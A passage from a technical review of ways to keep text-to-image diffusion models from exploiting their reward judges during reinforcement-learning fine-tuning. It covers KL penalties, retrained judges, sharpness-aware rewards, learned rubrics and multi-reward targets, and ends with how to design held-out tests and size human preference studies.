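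A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a frozen copy of its original self. In Flow-GRPO, the two draw each denoising step from bell curves of the same width $s$ but with different centres, $\mu_\theta$ for the trained generator and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the copy, so the divergence for that step is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s^2}.$$

The penalty is 0.125 for moving the centre by half a width and 0.5 for moving it by a full width, so doubling the move quadruples the penalty. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) notes that the penalty also makes the generator forget less of what it learned in its original training.

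Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different rewards, with and without the penalty. They adjusted the penalty's weight to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. The last two columns show automatic quality measures on DrawBench prompts, and higher scores are better for both.

| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the reward | Freedom from distortion | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
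| Untrained | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval (0.63 at the start) | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering (0.59) | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore (21.72) | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely reduced the reward in any of these runs. With GenEval or text rendering as the reward, it prevented most of the damage. With PickScore as the reward, it prevented a loss of diversity that neither quality measure can detect, so the PickScore rows make the penalty look unnecessary.

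Stopping early also keeps the generator close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' language experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, but Liu and colleagues say the two were not equivalent in theirs. Their penalised generator eventually reached the same reward as the unpenalised one and made better pictures, whereas stopping the unpenalised run early would have meant a lower reward. The penalised generator took longer to train, and reward hacking still occurred on some prompts.

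Early stopping requires a signal other than the reward, which may still be rising when quality starts to fall. If a developer picks the checkpoint with the best score on some other test, that score becomes slightly inflated too. Saving a checkpoint every 25 steps from step 100 to step 500 gives 17 to choose from. If all 17 were equally good and their scores had independent noise of 1.3 points, the best score would be about 2.3 points too high. The final measurement therefore needs new pictures and preferably a different judge.

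The penalty's main weakness is that it measures how far the generator moves, regardless of whether the pictures improve. It penalises correcting a hand as much as an equally large change that oversaturates the sky. The weight is also hard to choose. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a penalised Flow-GRPO baseline kept only 0.14 of the 1.12-point gain in PickScore achieved without the penalty. Liu and colleagues' penalised run kept 1.59 of 1.69 points. The base models differ, but a poorly tuned penalty in the later paper could easily explain most of this difference.

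Liu and colleagues used judges separate from the generator. The evidence is less encouraging when a generator judges its own images, because a KL penalty alone did not stop SOLACE from collapsing to blank pictures.

### Retraining the judge as the generator changes

Mao and colleagues' method, Adv-GRPO, changes the judge during training. For each prompt, another generator, Qwen-Image, produces eight reference pictures. If the average score of the generator being trained exceeds the references' average, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the judge to score the references high and that generator's pictures low. When the judge is PickScore, the method retrains only the last two layers of PickScore's image network.

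A judge trained perfectly for this task would give a picture $x$ the score

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where the two terms are its probabilities among the reference pictures and the generator's pictures. Suppose 10% of the references and 60% of the generator's pictures have garish colours. Garish pictures then score $0.1/0.7\approx0.14$ and the others $0.9/1.3\approx0.69$, so training starts to remove the garish colours. Once they are equally common in both sets, every picture scores 0.5 and the pressure stops.

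Adv-GRPO, which retrains the judge, reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as ordinary Flow-GRPO's 22.82. Twelve expert raters compared pictures for 100 prompts and preferred Adv-GRPO's for image quality 70% of the time. The baseline appears to be Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, because the penalised version scored only 21.84. Flow-GRPO with a well-tuned penalty would have been a stronger baseline. Training on PickScore still made pictures better looking but lowered their image quality somewhat compared with the untrained generator's, so retraining the judge did not remove all of its bias.

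In another version, the judge is DINOv2 with a small added network that learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones. It scores the whole picture and randomly chosen patches. Raters preferred the look of this version's pictures to the untrained generator's 72.4% of the time, and GenEval rose from 0.61 to 0.69. The result is more convincing because the trained generator also beat two controls. It beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning in over 70% of comparisons on both looks and quality. Against a generator rewarded for a fixed measure of DINO similarity, it won 75.2% of comparisons on looks and 66.3% on quality, which suggests that updating the judge helped.

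The reference pictures also limit the method. The judge learns to penalise any difference from Qwen-Image's pictures, including improvements. If Qwen-Image tends towards one style or has a recurring fault, the judge rewards the generator for copying it. Much of the new information in this loop also comes from a separate generator, so its success is weak evidence about self-judging. The general approach of updating an image judge alongside the model it trains doesn't depend on such references. *AdaNAT* (2024) had already proposed it as a way to resist overfitting to a fixed reward.

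### Removing narrow peaks from the reward

Some training methods compute how the judge's score would change with each pixel and pass this gradient back through the generator. This is efficient, but it resembles an adversarial attack, in which changes to a picture too small for people to notice greatly alter a network's output.

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace the score with the lowest score found near the picture:

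$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(x+\delta)\;\approx\;r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels and $\rho$ limits its size. For example, picture A might score 0.34 but fall to 0.22 after the worst allowed change, while picture B might score 0.30 and fall only to 0.29. Picture A then has the higher ordinary reward but the lower flattened reward. Kim and Sim make a similar small change to the generator's weights before computing each update, and their method does not require retraining the judge.

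Their analysis links narrow peaks to worse pictures. As HPSv2 training proceeded, the sharpness of the reward correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These measurements come from successive stages of training, so anything else that changed steadily could produce a similar correlation. The training experiments are better evidence. On the HPSv2 test prompts, a method called AlignProp lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, but AlignProp with flattening raised the score to 21.53.

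The training score also rose much further, from 24.93 with ordinary AlignProp to 32.02 with flattening, so the ordinary run may have trained badly. ReFL, the stronger method, gained less from flattening, with its PickScore rising from 21.96 to 22.13. For Stable Diffusion 3, several of the improvements printed beside the scores repeat those for Stable Diffusion XL. One gain is listed as 0.86, but the scores differ by only 0.36. In a study with 17 raters, the flattened versions won 57% to 68% of comparisons, though Kim and Sim say the study was too small for definite conclusions.

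Flattening can't correct a broad preference. If the score rises with colour strength at the same rate $g$ everywhere, the lowest nearby score is always $\rho|g|$ below the original. Subtracting that constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so training still makes the colours stronger.

### Rules that people can read

Another approach makes the judge's criteria visible. *AutoRubric-T2I* starts from 256 pairs of pictures with known human preferences. Gemini 3 Flash explains each choice and turns the explanations into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then gives the probability $p_j$ that a picture satisfies rule $j$, and a regression finds weights $w_j$ that best predict people's choices. The regression penalises large weights, which drives those of redundant rules to zero. Pairs that the surviving rules rank wrongly prompt new rules in the next round. The final reward, from about 20 rules, is

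$$R=\sum_j w_j\,p_j .$$

On a separate test of preference judgements, the rules raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 62.5%, from 59.4% when it compared the pictures directly. The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the reward, with a KL penalty. On short prompts from UniGenBench++, an extended version of UniGenBench, its score rose from 61.0 to 62.7, while training directly on HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. Thirty graduate students chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rule-trained generator's picture 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance.

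Readable rules can still encode questionable taste. In one set learned from HPSv3's preference data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. Three rules about including the requested subjects and objects have a combined weight of 0.62. Another rule, with a weight of 0.76, favors composition and atmosphere over literal accuracy, including object counts, when the picture is much more attractive. A developer can at least find and delete that rule, which is impossible with a preference score. Scoring is slower, though, because every picture needs about 20 passes through the judge.

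### Balancing several rewards

Adding a second reward makes it harder for the generator to exploit the first, but the developer then has to decide how much weight to give each. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed weights by setting targets for each prompt, because a plain grey wall may never score as highly as a fantasy castle, however well the generator draws it.

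Before training, the generator draws 50 pictures per prompt and several judges score them. One picture *dominates* another if it scores at least as high with every judge and higher with at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of pictures that no other picture dominates. Suppose three pictures have the following scores.

| Picture | First judge | Second judge | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
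| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |

C could improve towards either A or B. Optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets, pairs dominated pictures with frontier scores so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. The squared distance from C is 0.05 to A and 0.09 to B, so A is the closer target. Training then reduces these distances.

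Ba and colleagues say that early stopping halts training before a collapse but doesn't remove the cause, which they attribute to using one global target for all prompts. But the loss they criticise subtracts the rewards from a constant target, and changing a constant doesn't change the gradient. A more plausible reason for any benefit is that training towards a reachable target weakens as the scores approach it, whereas ordinary maximisation keeps pushing them higher.

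The method also uses GPT-4o to look for early signs of collapse, remove the responsible judge and return to an earlier checkpoint. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. This process removed CLIP and HPS, leaving two preference models called ICT and HP. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was trained this way, both remaining judges scored the new picture above the original on 48.0% of prompts, compared with 36.2% after training on HP alone. All four judges scored the new picture higher on only 17.1% of prompts, and CLIP scored it higher on 43.6%. Requiring every judge to prefer the new picture is therefore a much stricter test than comparing average scores.

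Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. The new generator won 76.3% of comparisons with the original and 61.3% with the version trained on HP alone. All seven reported win rates match a whole number of wins out of 93, which suggests that each may be based on only 93 decisions. If so, the 61.3% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the advantage over training on a single good judge is uncertain.

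### Rewarding a whole set of pictures

Scoring a set of pictures together can reward diversity, but training needs a score for each picture, and FID only scores whole sets. *AdaGen* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer a reward that scores pictures individually.

In a small group, a developer could score each picture by how much the average distance between pairs falls when that picture is removed. If a group has three identical pictures and a fourth at distance 1 from each, the average over the six pairs is 0.5. Removing the fourth lowers it to zero, so that picture scores $+0.5$. Removing one of the identical pictures raises it to 0.67, so each of those scores $-0.17$. This method would preserve rare styles, but the fourth picture might differ only because it is broken, so a diversity reward still needs to be paired with a judge of quality.

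The experiments with Adv-GRPO, flattened rewards, learned rules and prompt-specific targets all used judges separate from the generator, as did those with pairwise comparisons and ArtifactReward, covered earlier. These methods would not always be simple to apply to a generator that judges its own images. Adv-GRPO, for instance, retrains the judge, and if the judge shares weights with the generator, retraining could change the images as well as the scores.

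### Setting up the test

Developers can test whether any of these methods worked by setting aside test prompts before training begins. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, where its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When they trained on prompts for two to four objects, accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The gains therefore extended beyond the training prompts. But the detector used in training also scored these tests, so a trick that fools it could carry over to new objects too.

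The test also needs a judge from another model family, such as the second vision-language model that checked Hindsight Twins. Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty and saw the aesthetic score rise from 5.39 to 6.15 and ImageReward rise too, but they suspect that these measures overlap with PickScore. A question-answering model with different training data would be a better check, preferably alongside a detector or text-recognition program to check facts.

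The next step is to plot the training score and the held-out score against KL divergence from the original generator. Dividing the change in each score by that score's standard deviation across the original generator's pictures puts both on a similar scale. An invented run might look like this.

| KL divergence | Rise in training score | Rise in held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
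| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Both judges' scores rise up to a KL divergence of 10. Between 10 and 20, only the training judge's score rises, and after that the held-out score falls. The best checkpoint is probably near 10, and human raters should look at pictures from there and from the end of the run. KL divergence is a better horizontal axis than training steps because a higher learning rate can reach the same divergence in fewer steps. It is less useful for comparing different algorithms, as Gao and colleagues found with best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning.

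The comparison should also include simpler alternatives. *CANDOR* tested whether stronger guidance could match its gains, and *SRUM* trained on the same images without the judge's weights. Another useful control keeps the procedure the same but randomly shuffles the scores within each group. Any improvement that remains can't come from the judge's ability to tell good pictures from bad ones.

Developers can measure diversity as Kim and Cho did, by averaging the distance between the feature vectors of several pictures for the same prompt. The vectors should preferably come from a network that played no part in the reward. Suppose two pictures are 0.2 apart if they share a style and 0.6 apart if they don't. A generator that uses two styles equally has an average distance of 0.40, which falls to 0.24 if one style makes up 95% of the output. Like a diversity reward, this average means little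 without a measure of quality.

Finally, people should compare pictures from the two generators side by side, in random left-right order, without knowing which generator made each one. Both generators should use the same prompts, picture size and number of attempts, and each should run at its best guidance setting. Raters should judge prompt match, realism and appeal separately, because if they are asked only which picture is better, an attractive face could outweigh a missing object.

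### How many comparisons people need to make

If the two generators are equally good, each should win about half the time. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of $p$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{0.25}+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For $p=0.55$, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so $n$ is about 780.

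| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 70% | 47 |

SOLACE's rise in PickScore corresponded to a predicted win rate of 52%, and three rounds of SAIL corresponded to 55%. Confirming gains this small takes far more comparisons than most user studies in this field seem designed to collect.

Many ratings of a few prompts count for less because raters often see the same two pictures. If the new generator happens to draw a good giraffe and the old one a bad one, 30 people may all choose the new picture, but they have told the developer about only one prompt. With $N$ ratings in total, $m$ ratings per prompt and a correlation of $c$ between ratings of the same prompt, the number of independent comparisons they are worth is

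$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)c}.$$

*AutoRubric-T2I*'s study collected 600 ratings, 30 for each of 20 prompts. Its reported margin of error, about four points, matches that of 600 independent votes. If ratings of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the 600 ratings would be equivalent to about 88 independent votes, and the margin would be about ten points. The 44.8% would still be well above chance, but the size of the advantage would be much less certain. Mao and colleagues collected 12 ratings for each of 100 prompts. Even if all 12 raters always agreed, leaving only 100 independent votes, a 70% win rate would be four standard errors above 50%.

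More raters can't make up for too few prompts. With the same correlation of 0.2, matching 780 independent comparisons takes 780 prompts with one rating each, or about 280 prompts with five ratings each. With fewer than about 156 prompts, no number of raters is enough. Each rater's answers can also be correlated, because someone who likes strong colour will favour it on every prompt. A study therefore needs a range of raters too.

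### How many of those labels a judge can replace

A developer could reduce this work by having a model judge every picture and people check a random sample, then using the sample to estimate and correct the error in the judge's average score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

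A simple case shows where this limit comes from. Suppose people label each picture correct or incorrect, and their labels count as the truth. If the judge has scored a very large number of pictures and its verdicts have correlation $r$ with the human labels, the best linear correction multiplies the number of human labels needed by $1-r^2$. Let the generator be right with probability $p$, at least one half, and let the judge's verdicts be right equally often and positively correlated with the truth. The correlation is highest when the judge never accepts an incorrect picture, which gives

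$$r^2=1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

A judge that is no more accurate than the generator can save at most half of the labels. If both are right 90% of the time, the judge saves at most 44%. If the judge's errors are split equally between accepting incorrect pictures and rejecting correct ones, it saves only 20%. As the generator improves, a fixed judge becomes less useful for checking it unless the judge was already more accurate.

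When two generators are similar and each wins about half the time, the correlation is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with people. A judge that agrees with people on 75% of pairs has a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the 780 comparisons to 585. The best metric for looks in WeGenBench agreed with experts on 63% of pairs, which would reduce the 780 comparisons only to about 730.
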